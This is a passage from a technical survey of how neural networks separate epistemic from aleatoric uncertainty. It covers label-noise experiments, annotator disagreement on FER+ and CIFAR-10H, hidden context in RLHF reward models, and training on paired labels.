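De Jong and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet with an ensemble of three larger networks trained from random starting weights. To save computation, they used four noise levels (0%, 25%, 50% and 75%), four training-set sizes and a single run. Mutual information, the epistemic estimate, followed training-set size closely, with a correlation of about 0.97, while its correlation with label noise was only 0.015 in absolute value. They conclude that the epistemic estimate was both consistent and orthogonal. The aleatoric estimate was not orthogonal, since its correlation with the effect of training-set size was 0.947 in absolute value.

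This is the best result for the standard view so far, though it comes from four points on one curve. It also depends on the measure of disagreement. Two other measures, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of members and the variance of their probabilities, had absolute correlations of 0.687 and 0.635 with the noise. The paper doesn't give the signs of these correlations, so disagreement by these measures could have risen or fallen as noise increased.

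The results were much worse for pretrained networks. De Jong and colleagues made three copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned each on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. Each uncertainty estimate almost perfectly tracked the kind of uncertainty it was not meant to measure, with correlations of 0.904 and 0.985 (the paper's text and table assign these two values differently). The epistemic estimates were also very small, which makes sense because copies that start from identical weights tend to make similar predictions.

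The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the ensemble trained from scratch consisted of ten networks with a smaller architecture. Pretraining also cannot explain all the correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found. Their ImageNet networks were pretrained, but their CIFAR-10 networks, which de Jong and colleagues say were trained from scratch, had correlations at least as high.

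### The rise as a ratio

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, measured the size of the response. They replaced a share $\alpha$ of the training labels with labels drawn uniformly from all classes, retrained the networks, and averaged both estimates over a clean test set. Their entanglement ratio divides the relative change in the epistemic estimate by the relative change in the aleatoric one:

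$$R(\alpha)=\frac{\big(\bar u_e(\alpha)-\bar u_e(0)\big)/\bar u_e(0)}{\big(\bar u_a(\alpha)-\bar u_a(0)\big)/\bar u_a(0)}.$$

A ratio of 0 means the epistemic estimate did not change, and 1 means both estimates changed by the same percentage. Toure and Stephens regard values above 0.3 as substantial contamination. They report absolute values, so a fall counts the same as a rise.

Their main networks have a low-rank posterior. They write each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and learn a Gaussian for each entry of the thin matrices, so the weights can vary in fewer directions than under a full-rank posterior, which has a separate Gaussian for each weight. In end-to-end training the whole network learns from the corrupted labels, while in transfer learning they froze a large network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a Bayesian output layer on top of it. The table gives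 the ratios for mutual information.

| Labels replaced | Fashion-MNIST, end-to-end, low-rank | CIFAR-10, end-to-end, low-rank | CIFAR-10, transfer, low-rank | CIFAR-10, transfer, full-rank | CIFAR-100, transfer, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.040 | 1.830 | 0.325 | 0.373 |
| 20% | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.344 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.991 | 0.077 | 0.092 |
| 40% | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.832 | 0.048 | 0.069 |
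| 50% | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.737 | 0.026 | 0.052 |

With end-to-end training, the epistemic estimate hardly responded to the noise. The type of posterior made some difference. On Fashion-MNIST, the average ratio was about 0.01 for the low-rank posterior and about 0.1 for both the full-rank posterior and dropout sampling. Toure and Stephens also propose an epistemic measure that divides each class's variance by twice its mean probability and sums the results. This measure approximates mutual information and gave slightly lower ratios in nine of the ten end-to-end conditions.

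With transfer learning on CIFAR-10, the low-rank ratio was between 0.7 and 1.8. Toure and Stephens say this isolates the training regime as the cause, because the data and the type of posterior are the same. But the frozen network was also a different and much larger one than the small network they trained end-to-end. Their other results don't fit a simple rule about transfer learning either, since the same low-rank method had a ratio of 0.052 with transfer learning on CIFAR-100 when half the labels were random.

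The ratio is very sensitive to the initial size of the epistemic estimate. On CIFAR-10 with transfer learning, replacing half the labels raised the mutual information of the low-rank model from 0.0045 to 0.047 nats, and that of the full-rank model from 0.039 to 0.072. The increases, 0.043 and 0.033 nats, are similar, but the ratios are 0.737 and 0.026, mainly because the low-rank model started so close to zero. The full-rank model's ratio is low even though its epistemic estimate almost doubled, so its aleatoric estimate must have risen more than thirtyfold.

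### How much of the rise is correct

All these tests count any change in the epistemic estimate caused by label noise as an error. That is too strict, because noisy labels carry less information. A model learns less from them than from the same number of clean labels, so part of the rise in its epistemic estimate could be correct.

How much epistemic uncertainty should rise depends on the measure. In linear regression with a weak prior, the epistemic variance should double when the noise variance doubles, so a test that counts any increase as an error would fail even a perfect method.

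Mutual information behaves differently. Let $F(x)$ be the Fisher information, which measures how much one label at $x$ reveals about the parameters, and let $\bar F$ be its average over inputs. When the model is correct and has $d$ parameters, and the number of examples $N$ is large, the posterior covariance is about $(N\bar F)^{-1}$, and the mutual information at $x$ is about half the trace of $F(x)(N\bar F)^{-1}$. Averaging over inputs gives

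$$\bar I\approx\frac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\bar F\,(N\bar F)^{-1}\big)=\frac{d}{2N}.$$

The noise cancels out, as it did for the coin, where $d=1$, because noisy labels leave more doubt about the parameters but each parameter also has less effect on a noisy outcome. De Jong and colleagues are therefore right to expect a flat line for mutual information in this ideal case.

With few examples, the cancellation can fail. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two rules that predict opposite labels for an image. If labels are always right, the mutual information is 0.693 nats before the first label and 0 after it. If one label in ten is wrong, the mutual information is 0.368 nats before the first label and, on average, 0.146 after it. The noise has therefore correctly raised the epistemic uncertainty after one label from 0 to 0.146 nats. Such increases are limited, because the expected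 mutual information, summed over all successive labels, equals the total information that the labels carry about the rule. Random corruption cannot add to that total, so a higher value late in training requires a lower one earlier.

Neural networks do not meet the conditions for the $d/(2N)$ formula, so a rough empirical allowance is useful too. If an image has a given label with probability $p$, then after corruption it has that label with probability $q=(1-\alpha)p+\alpha/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Estimating $p$ as precisely as before takes

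$$\frac{q(1-q)}{(1-\alpha)^2\,p(1-p)}$$

times as many labels. With ten classes and half the labels replaced, this factor is 3.4 for $p=0.5$ and 11 for $p=0.9$. Corrupting half the labels would thus do about as much harm as discarding 70% to 91% of the data. In the CIFAR-10 ensembles of Wimmer and colleagues, cutting the data to 10% slightly more than doubled the epistemic estimate. This allowance is generous, because it concerns uncertainty about the clean label, whereas the networks learn to predict the corrupted one.

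Slower learning could therefore explain the near doubling in the full-rank transfer model. It can't plausibly explain the tenfold rise in the low-rank one, since no reduction of the training set in Wimmer and colleagues' experiment raised the estimate by more than a factor of 4.7. The networks differ, so this comparison only checks the order of magnitude. There is little to explain in the end-to-end models, because with a ratio of 0.02, even a tenfold increase in the aleatoric estimate would accompany only an 18% change in the epistemic one. For the brain recordings the question remains open, because the correlations don't show how large the changes were. Each network there learned from one person's recordings, and with so little data a real increase in epistemic uncertainty is likely.

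Using accuracy as a stand-in for aleatoric uncertainty causes a further problem. De Jong and colleagues describe corrupting only the training labels. With ten classes and 90% of the labels replaced at random, the right class still has a frequency of 0.19 and every other class 0.09. A learner with unlimited data would still pick the right class every time, and its accuracy on clean test labels would not drop until the corruption was complete. Any earlier loss of accuracy comes from imperfect learning, which is epistemic, although the experiment uses it as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information can stay flat even as accuracy falls, because when the right class leads by only 0.10, a small error in the probabilities is enough to change the network's choice.

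### What random flips leave out

Uniform random replacement corrupts the labels of clear and borderline images equally often, whereas two radiologists with different thresholds disagree mostly on borderline images. An uncertainty estimate can therefore pass these tests by responding to the overall noise level without identifying which images have conflicting labels. De Jong and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they measured averages over whole data sets and not whether the estimates are right for individual images.

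The results should carry over fairly well to one kind of source conflict. If each image appears once, a randomly chosen radiologist labels it, and the image contains no clue to who that was, the training pairs look just like pairs with random label errors that are more common near the threshold. An ensemble trained on the pooled labels should then treat the radiologists' conflict like random flips, and the end-to-end results suggest that it would count most of the conflict as aleatoric uncertainty.

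The results do not apply if the images contain traces of their source, such as a border that only one hospital's scanner adds. A network can then learn a separate rule for each hospital, which reduces the conflict even though nobody recorded the source. Randomly flipped labels also do not come from distinct sources, so an experiment with them cannot show whether training each ensemble member on a different source would expose a conflict.

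De Jong and colleagues considered using real disagreement among annotators, such as the ten opinions on each face in FER+. They decided against it because disagreement can come from a truly ambiguous expression or from distinguishing features that are hard to find. In the second case, the face is also harder for a network to learn, so both kinds of uncertainty would rise together.

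## Data whose sources really disagree

In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), Inoshita and Ueno found that both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates on FER+ tend to be higher where annotators' votes are more divided. They trained five networks with different random seeds. For each test face, they compared the ensemble's estimates with the share of votes that did not go to the most popular emotion. The rank correlation with this share was 0.657 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.586 for mutual information, the epistemic estimate.

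The epistemic estimate was better at picking out disputed faces than at detecting unfamiliar images, its intended use. It was higher for a face with high annotator disagreement than for another face 86% of the time, but higher for a heavily corrupted picture than for a clean one only 70% of the time. Inoshita and Ueno still found separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty useful. When they rejected images with high epistemic estimates, they kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces as when they used a single uncertainty score, while rejecting the same share of unfamiliar images.

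The annotators' votes were not in the training data, so this may not be conflict appearing as epistemic uncertainty, although it looks like it. Each training face was labelled only with the emotion that most annotators had chosen, so the training data could conflict only where similar faces had different labels. A face that divides people between fear and surprise probably lies near a boundary that is hard to learn, where more examples would help. The rise in epistemic uncertainty may therefore be partly correct. The experiment also did not test whether the networks were misspecified.

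### What the annotators' votes are compared with

*Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration* (2019), an earlier study of pictures of emotions, found no rise in the epistemic estimate as annotators disagreed more. It measured disagreement as the probability that two randomly drawn annotators choose different labels. This probability had a correlation of 0.301 with the aleatoric estimate and −0.027 with the epistemic estimate, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero.

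Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight networks from three architecture families on FER+ and CIFAR-10H, which adds labels from about 50 people to each CIFAR-10 test image. The table gives rank correlations with human disagreement. Inoshita and Ueno measured disagreement among networks with mutual information, while Singh and Pakrashi used the entropy of the eight predicted classes.

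| Study | Images | Average entropy of the networks | Disagreement among the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoshita and Ueno | FER+ | 0.657 | 0.586 |
| Singh and Pakrashi | FER+ | 0.572 | 0.421 |
| Singh and Pakrashi | CIFAR-10H | 0.363 | 0.315 |

In every row, the average entropy follows human disagreement more closely than disagreement among the networks does. This fits the standard view, although the differences are modest.

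Singh and Pakrashi instead emphasise that on 50.4% of CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of FER+ faces, all eight networks predicted the same class while the annotators were divided. The CIFAR-10H figure includes many images with little disagreement, because a single dissenter among 50 people counts as a division. Human entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.075 across all CIFAR-10H images, about what two dissenters would produce, and most of the disputed images were below that average. Networks can also agree on a class without being confident in it, but these networks' average confidence was above 0.95 on 84% of CIFAR-10H images, including many of the disputed ones.

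Singh and Pakrashi trained the networks on one label per image, as Inoshita and Ueno did, so the networks had little chance to learn about these disputes. Singh and Pakrashi regard confident agreement as the expected result of such training. Their experiment shows that networks do not reliably learn human disagreement without contradictory labels in their training data, but it can't show how such labels would affect the networks' uncertainty estimates.

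Studies in this area also tend to assume in advance which kind of uncertainty disagreement reflects. For example, *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats disagreement between annotators as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, even when each annotator is reliable and confident. On that assumption, a correlation between disagreement and the aleatoric estimate counts as a success. But if the annotators follow different rules that someone could record, the same correlation means that the aleatoric estimate includes uncertainty that recording those rules could remove.

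### When the networks train on every rater's label

In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline organs and other structures in medical images, using training data with conflicting outlines. Three to six raters had outlined each image, and each rater's version was a separate training example, so the same image had several different targets.

They compared two ensembles of five networks. In one, every network trained on all the images with a different random seed. In the other, each network left out a different fifth of the images, as in cross-validation. They then measured how well the entropy of the average prediction matched the variance among the raters across each image.

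| Images | Match with raters, same data | Match with raters, a fifth left out |
|---|---|---|
| MRI scans | 0.545 | 0.544 |
| CT scans | 0.492 | 0.503 |
| Photographs of the retina | 0.729 | 0.737 |

Leaving out images improved the match slightly on two of the three data sets. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that training on different images can partly imitate the raters' ambiguity. However, the improvement is at most 0.011, and every member of both ensembles saw labels from all the raters. An ensemble with one rater per member would be a much more direct test. Also, the entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty, so even a match of 0.7 does not show whether the raters' disagreement was counted as aleatoric or epistemic.

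Kirscher and colleagues also found that the term "deep ensemble" can be misleading, because seven of ten earlier segmentation studies that claimed to use deep ensembles had trained the members on different parts of the data. The spread among the members in those studies combines the effects of the random seed and missing examples.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) tested this more directly by training networks on two annotators' labels for each CIFAR-10H image. Most existing methods underestimated epistemic uncertainty, giving a variance for their predicted probabilities that was smaller than the actual squared error. One simple baseline overestimated it. Training on contradictory labels therefore did not generally inflate the epistemic estimate in this test.

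*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) trained networks to identify emotions in Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people. The networks learned from either the majority label or the share of votes for each emotion. Across 23 emotions, the paper measured the correlation between the average aleatoric estimate for an emotion and how often annotators disagreed about it. With the paper's own sampling method, the correlation was 0.556 for majority labels and 0.489 for vote shares. With an ensemble, it was 0.359 and 0.290.

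Training on the actual disagreement oddly gave the lower correlation, but this may be chance, since there were only 23 emotions and the intervals for the paper's own method run from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlations also cover only the aleatoric estimate, so they don't show whether the conflict raised the epistemic one.

In medical grading, *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025) found that a network's average entropy rose with the number of dissenting pathologists, but entropy combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Beyond Performance Metrics* (2026) maps an epistemic estimate for networks that grade white matter damage on brain scans. It suggests that borderline grades and differences between raters may have influenced its results, but it did not measure this effect. None of these annotator studies shows that misspecification turned the raters' conflict into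 epistemic uncertainty.

### One score for raters with different criteria

Preference data gives a clearer case of misspecification. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers of language models show raters two answers to a prompt and ask which is better. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

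Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers $a$ and $b$ have scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, the probability that a rater prefers $a$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

This formula can represent any split among raters on a single pair. Equal scores, for instance, give a probability of one half. But the formula can fail when the same scores have to explain several pairs.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions. Answer A gives them in full, B refuses but offers safe advice, and C only refuses. Sixty percent of raters judge by helpfulness and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% judge by harmlessness and rank them B, C, A. If raters compare each pair equally often, the scores with the lowest loss are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

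| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Probability in the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |

No set of scores reproduces the raters' choices, so the model is misspecified no matter how much data it is trained on. This distorts its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. Every rater prefers B to C, so the entropy for that pair should be 0, but the model's estimate is 0.46 nats. Raters are divided between A and C, and the model's estimate for that pair is 0.53 nats instead of the correct 0.67.

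The epistemic estimate goes to zero. The best scores are unique up to a constant added to all three, so every member of an ensemble trained on enough of these comparisons would predict the same probabilities. Misspecification alone does not make the members disagree, but they would disagree if some were trained only on the helpfulness raters' comparisons and others only on the harmlessness raters' comparisons.

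### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) gave the first general account of this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's identity, the criterion the rater was asked to use, and passing influences such as the day of the week. In the terms used so far, hidden context is a hidden source variable.

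They proved that a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each alternative. In the example, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. B therefore gets the highest score even though most raters prefer A to B.

One might want to rank answers by their average value to all raters, which depends on how strongly each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons, even an unlimited number of them. The remaining uncertainty is like the part that Young calls mechanism-reducible, because only a different kind of data, such as numerical ratings, could remove it.

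Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible values instead of one score. In the simpler version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is enough to repair the example. Give A a mean of 0.253 and a standard deviation of 1, B a mean of 0, and C a mean of −0.01, with standard deviations of 0.001 for B and C. The predicted preferences are then 60%, 100% and 60%. The conflict appears as a large variance for A, the answer that raters with different criteria value differently.

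Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a data set in which half the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The reward model did not receive the criterion as an input. They summarised the effect of hidden context with

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[s^2(a)]},$$

the share of the variation in value that the answers themselves explain. A lower $r^2$ means more hidden context. The categorical version in the table replaces the Gaussian with probabilities for a fixed set of values.

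| Training comparisons | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The theory predicts that combining the criteria lowers $r^2$, and the drop in both versions supports it. However, the two versions give quite different values for the same data, so 0.53 is not a reliable measure of how much the raters' criteria matter.

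The learned variance also helped reduce how often the reward model preferred harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers, and paired a safe answer with a harmful one for each. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. The categorical model preferred it in 32.1% of pairs when answers were compared by their average values, but in only 13.4% when they were compared by values near the bottom of each answer's range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed at 66.2%.

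Siththaranjan and colleagues state that this variance represents hidden context rather than uncertainty from limited data, which is what an epistemic estimate usually measures, and that it can remain even with unlimited data. It is aleatoric for a developer who sees only the answers, but becomes epistemic if the developer could find out which criterion each rater used.

However, comparisons do not determine the size of the variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The two parts of $r^2$ grow by the same factor, so $r^2$ is unaffected, but a variance of 4 in one model may mean the same as a variance of 1 in another.

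Fang and colleagues fix the scale by asking whether each answer's value exceeds two thresholds. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and the chances of exceeding them are 84% and 50%, the answer's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. They took these threshold labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the resulting variances depend on those models as well as on the raters.

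### Disagreements that nobody arranged

In the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the developers had told raters which criterion to use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied conflicts among raters who had the same instructions. They used two preference datasets with three to five raters per pair, and found that raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other.

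Zhang and colleagues examined two samples of these conflicts. The most common cause was the length or level of detail of the answers, which contributed to 38% of cases in one sample and 44% in the other. Vague prompts accounted for about a fifth, and errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in taste or interpretation, and comparatively little could be random mistakes.

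Ordinary reward models did not reflect this disagreement. One model, trained on the raters' combined judgements, predicted ratings on a five-point scale. The average gap between its scores for two answers was 1.57 when the raters agreed on the better answer, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and some the other. Training on every individual judgement did not solve the problem. Models that predict a distribution were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, with a detection rate 16 percentage points higher.

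These results do not isolate misspecification as the cause of the failure, because an ordinary reward model could represent an evenly disputed pair by giving both answers the same score. The model may have failed because one score per answer cannot fit all the pairs together, or because it had not learned to recognise which new pairs people would dispute. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), a more flexible model more often predicted a distribution with several peaks when repeated human ratings were more divided. Here too, the conflict appeared in one model's predicted distribution, not in disagreement between models.

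### Ten reward models trained on the same preferences

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained an ensemble of ten reward models on the same preferences with the same settings and found that they gave widely different scores to the same answer. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports such disagreements on a scale from 1 to 20, with the median variance of the preferred answer's score ranging from 3.81 for ordinary chat to 5.14 for prompts about safety.

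Some of that variance has no effect on the predictions. Adding 5 to all of a Bradley–Terry model's scores changes none of its predicted preferences, so the overall level of the scores may differ between networks. Subtracting one answer's score from another's removes this offset. The variance of the difference was smaller, averaging 2.37 for chat and 0.09 for reasoning problems.

Reward models might disagree more about chat because raters do, since taste matters more in conversation than in a reasoning problem with one right answer. But the models might also have learned less from their chat examples, or the chat pairs might have been harder to distinguish. Without the raters' votes on the same pairs, we can't tell these explanations apart from the variances alone.

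Banerjee and colleagues train a language model to change its behaviour less where the reward models disagree more. In a simulated choice between three options, this lowered the chance of ending up worse than at the start from 39% to 0.15%. The method protects against errors that differ from one reward model to the next, but it would not help in the example with answers A, B and C, where every reward model settles on the same wrong probabilities. The variance in distributional preference learning is useful there because it comes from a single model and describes disagreement between raters.

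### One language model, many answers

Language models also learn from texts that contradict one another. Suppose half the texts that mention a company's founding give the year as 1912 and half as 1921. The model predicts the next word with a softmax, so it can give each year a probability of exactly one half. This minimizes its loss if it cannot distinguish the two groups of texts.

Ten answers sampled from this model's probabilities for the year will include 1912 about five times and 1921 about five times. This resembles an ensemble with five members on each side, but all the answers come from one set of parameters. The entropy formula therefore has only one member, so the mutual information is zero and all 0.693 nats go into the aleatoric estimate. Repeated sampling shows how spread out one model's probabilities are, but not whether another training run would have led to different probabilities.

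Even one answer from each of ten separately trained models would not show whether the models disagree. If every model gives 1912 and 1921 a probability of one half each, the answers will split about evenly. They will also split evenly if five models give 1912 a probability of one and the other five do the same for 1921. Only the models' probabilities would distinguish the two cases.

Sampled answers also depend on temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random. If a model gives the two years probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the more likely year, so the disagreement among its answers disappears without any change in what it has learned.

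Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) note in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that this stated confidence can correlate surprisingly well with performance. But a single confidence score combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

The prediction that a model will give each of the two years a probability of 50% follows from the loss, but the studies discussed here do not test it. A test would require training several models on each of several datasets that differ only in their share of contradictory statements, then comparing the models' probabilities as well as their answers. Until this is done, it is an open question whether large language models learn the frequencies of conflicting claims or whether different models become confident in different claims.

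### Varying the context instead of the parameters

Real texts usually contain traces of their source. If one encyclopedia dates an event to 1912 and another to 1921, a language model may learn to associate each year with the style of the encyclopedia that gives it. A neutrally worded question then leaves the model uncertain which source to follow, and naming the source would remove that uncertainty.

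Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should include cases like this. They define it as whatever uncertainty an available experiment could reduce, and the experiment may consist of adding information to the prompt. For a question $X$, an answer $Y$ and extra context $C$, the reducible part is

$$I(Y;C\mid X)=H[P(Y\mid X)]-\mathbb{E}_{C}\,H[P(Y\mid X,C)].$$

This has the same form as the mutual information in an ensemble, except that the context varies instead of the parameters. Suppose the model gives 1912 a probability of 90% when the prompt names one encyclopedia and 10% when it names the other. With a neutral prompt, the model splits evenly between the two answers, for an entropy of 0.693 nats. Naming the source lowers the entropy to 0.325 nats, so 0.368 nats are epistemic under the wider definition. An ensemble of identical copies of the model would still have no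 spread.

Varying the parameters therefore tests whether the models have learned different things, while varying the context tests whether one model lacks information in its prompt. Researchers disagree about what to call the uncertainty measured by varying the context. In a 2024 method, Hou and colleagues compute it by adding clarifications to a question, and they label it aleatoric. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise this label because clarifications are meant to reduce the uncertainty.

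Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also apply the formula to work by Du and colleagues, who gave language models different contexts, some of which could contradict what the models had learned in training. The more these contexts reduce the entropy of the answer, the more the answer depends on the context. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues interpret a large reduction as a sign of "shaky knowledge" in the model's parameters. That is plausible, but a model that has learned to rely on any text in its prompt would show the same effect for facts it learned well in training.

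The approach can only find sources of uncertainty that someone has thought to test. It also works only if the model has learned how the context relates to the answer. If the training texts didn't indicate which encyclopedia they came from, naming one in the prompt would leave both years at 50%, and the measured gain would be zero even though the source explains every contradiction in the data.

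## How to tell conflict from ignorance in practice

Suppose a network gives each of a large group of X-rays a 50% probability that the patient needs a cast. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz et al., 2024) describes two situations that would produce this number. In the first, every scan is ambiguous, and doctors split evenly on each one. In the second, half the scans clearly call for a cast and half clearly do not, but the network cannot tell them apart. With one label per scan, half the labels are 1 and half are 0 in both situations, however many scans are added. A second, independent label for each scan distinguishes the situations, because the two labels will differ on about half the scans in the first and on none in the second.

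Second labels cost money, so it would be useful to have a loss function that could train a network to estimate its epistemic uncertainty from ordinary labels.

### Why single labels cannot train an epistemic estimate

Some networks output a second-order distribution directly. Let $Q$ be such a network's distribution over the probability $p$ of heads. An obvious way to train it is to average an ordinary loss $L_1$ over $Q$:

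$$L_2(Q,y)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\,L_1(p,y).$$

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows why minimising average loss fails to teach a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty. Consider a network that outputs a distribution $Q$ over the probability that a coin lands heads. If half the tosses in the data land heads, a $Q$ with all its weight on 0.5 has an average log loss of 0.693, while a uniform $Q$ has a loss of 1. Because log loss is convex, spreading $Q$ out around the same mean always raises the loss. Training therefore pushes all the weight onto the observed frequency, however few labels there are. After a single toss that landed heads, $Q$ would have all its weight on the coin always landing heads.

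Several methods add a penalty, $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $Q$ to a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues argue that no fixed $\lambda$ solves the problem. For log loss the effect is easy to calculate. If a share $k$ of the tosses are heads and every toss carries the penalty, the $Q$ with the lowest loss is

$$Q(p)\propto p^{\,k/\lambda}(1-p)^{(1-k)/\lambda},$$

which is the coin posterior after $1/\lambda$ tosses. With $\lambda=0.01$, the network reports the uncertainty of someone who has seen a hundred tosses, whether it has seen ten or a million. The paper's simulations behave as if the penalty applied once to the whole data set, so the reported uncertainty does fall as tosses accumulate. Its level is still arbitrary: 10,000 tosses with $\lambda=10$ give the same value as 100 tosses with $\lambda=0.1$.

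A cleverer loss would not help. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, consider any loss that compares a reported distribution $\hat Q$ with a single outcome. For a learner whose actual belief is $Q$, with mean $\bar p$, the expected loss of reporting $\hat Q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[L_2(\hat Q,y)\big]=\sum_y \bar p(y)\,L_2(\hat Q,y).$$

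The expected loss of a report depends on a person's belief only through the belief's mean. One person may be sure that a coin is fair, while another is sure that it has either two heads or two tails and thinks the two equally likely. Both beliefs give heads a mean probability of 0.5, so every report has the same expected loss for both people, and no loss of this kind can reward each of them for reporting their own belief. Bengs and colleagues conclude that no meaningful loss seems to reward truthful reports of epistemic uncertainty the way log loss rewards truthful reports of ordinary probabilities.

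The argument fails if the loss compares the report with two labels for the same input, because the expected loss then depends on the average of $p(y_1)\,p(y_2)$, which differs between the two people.

### Two answers to one question

Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be two labels, each 0 or 1, drawn independently for one input whose true probability of a 1 is $p$. Averaging over all the inputs that the network treats alike gives

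$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=\mathbb{E}[p^2]-(\mathbb{E}[p])^2=\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The covariance of two labels that anyone can collect therefore equals the variance of a probability that nobody observes.

| True probabilities in the group | Both labels 1 | Both labels 0 | Labels differ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
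| Half 1, half 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

A single label has a variance of 0.25 in every row. None of this variance is epistemic if the outcome is known to be 50/50, but all of it is epistemic if the outcome is fixed but unknown.

*Experts Don't Cheat* turns this into a training method. The network predicts both labels at once, which for ten classes means a ten-by-ten table of probabilities, and trains with ordinary log loss. Its epistemic variance for answer $y$ is

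$$V(y\mid x)=\hat p(y\mid x)\,\big(\hat p(y\mid y,x)-\hat p(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $\hat p(y\mid y,x)$ is the probability of $y$ as the second answer when the first was also $y$. The title refers to a student who peeks at a neighbour's answer, which helps only a student who did not know the answer. For a known 50/50 outcome the probability stays at 0.5 after the peek, so $V=0$. For an unknown certain outcome it jumps to 1, and $V=0.5\times0.5=0.25$.

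The guarantee requires calibrated pair predictions, meaning that pairs the network gives a probability of 20% occur 20% of the time. $V$ then equals the average squared gap between the predicted and the true probability, over the inputs that the network treats alike. It follows that at most a share $\beta$ of those inputs can have a gap of $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ or more. This bound is loose. With $V=0.0025$, a typical gap is 0.05, but the bound only guarantees that at least 95% of the inputs have a gap below about 0.22.

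With two classes, held-out pairs can also correct a badly calibrated network. For any prediction $\hat p$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_1-\hat p)(Y_2-\hat p)\mid x\big]=(p-\hat p)^2.$$

The noise cancels because the two labels are independent. With one label per input it does not cancel, so DEUP needs a separate estimate of the noise.

In the paper's CIFAR-10H test, networks trained on pairs predicted their own squared error much better than the existing methods. A harder version added classes and scrambled the centre of each image to make the networks fit badly. The table gives averages over eight runs, summed over classes.

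| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted variance, harder | Actual squared error, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Gaussian-process output layer, single labels | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network, pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
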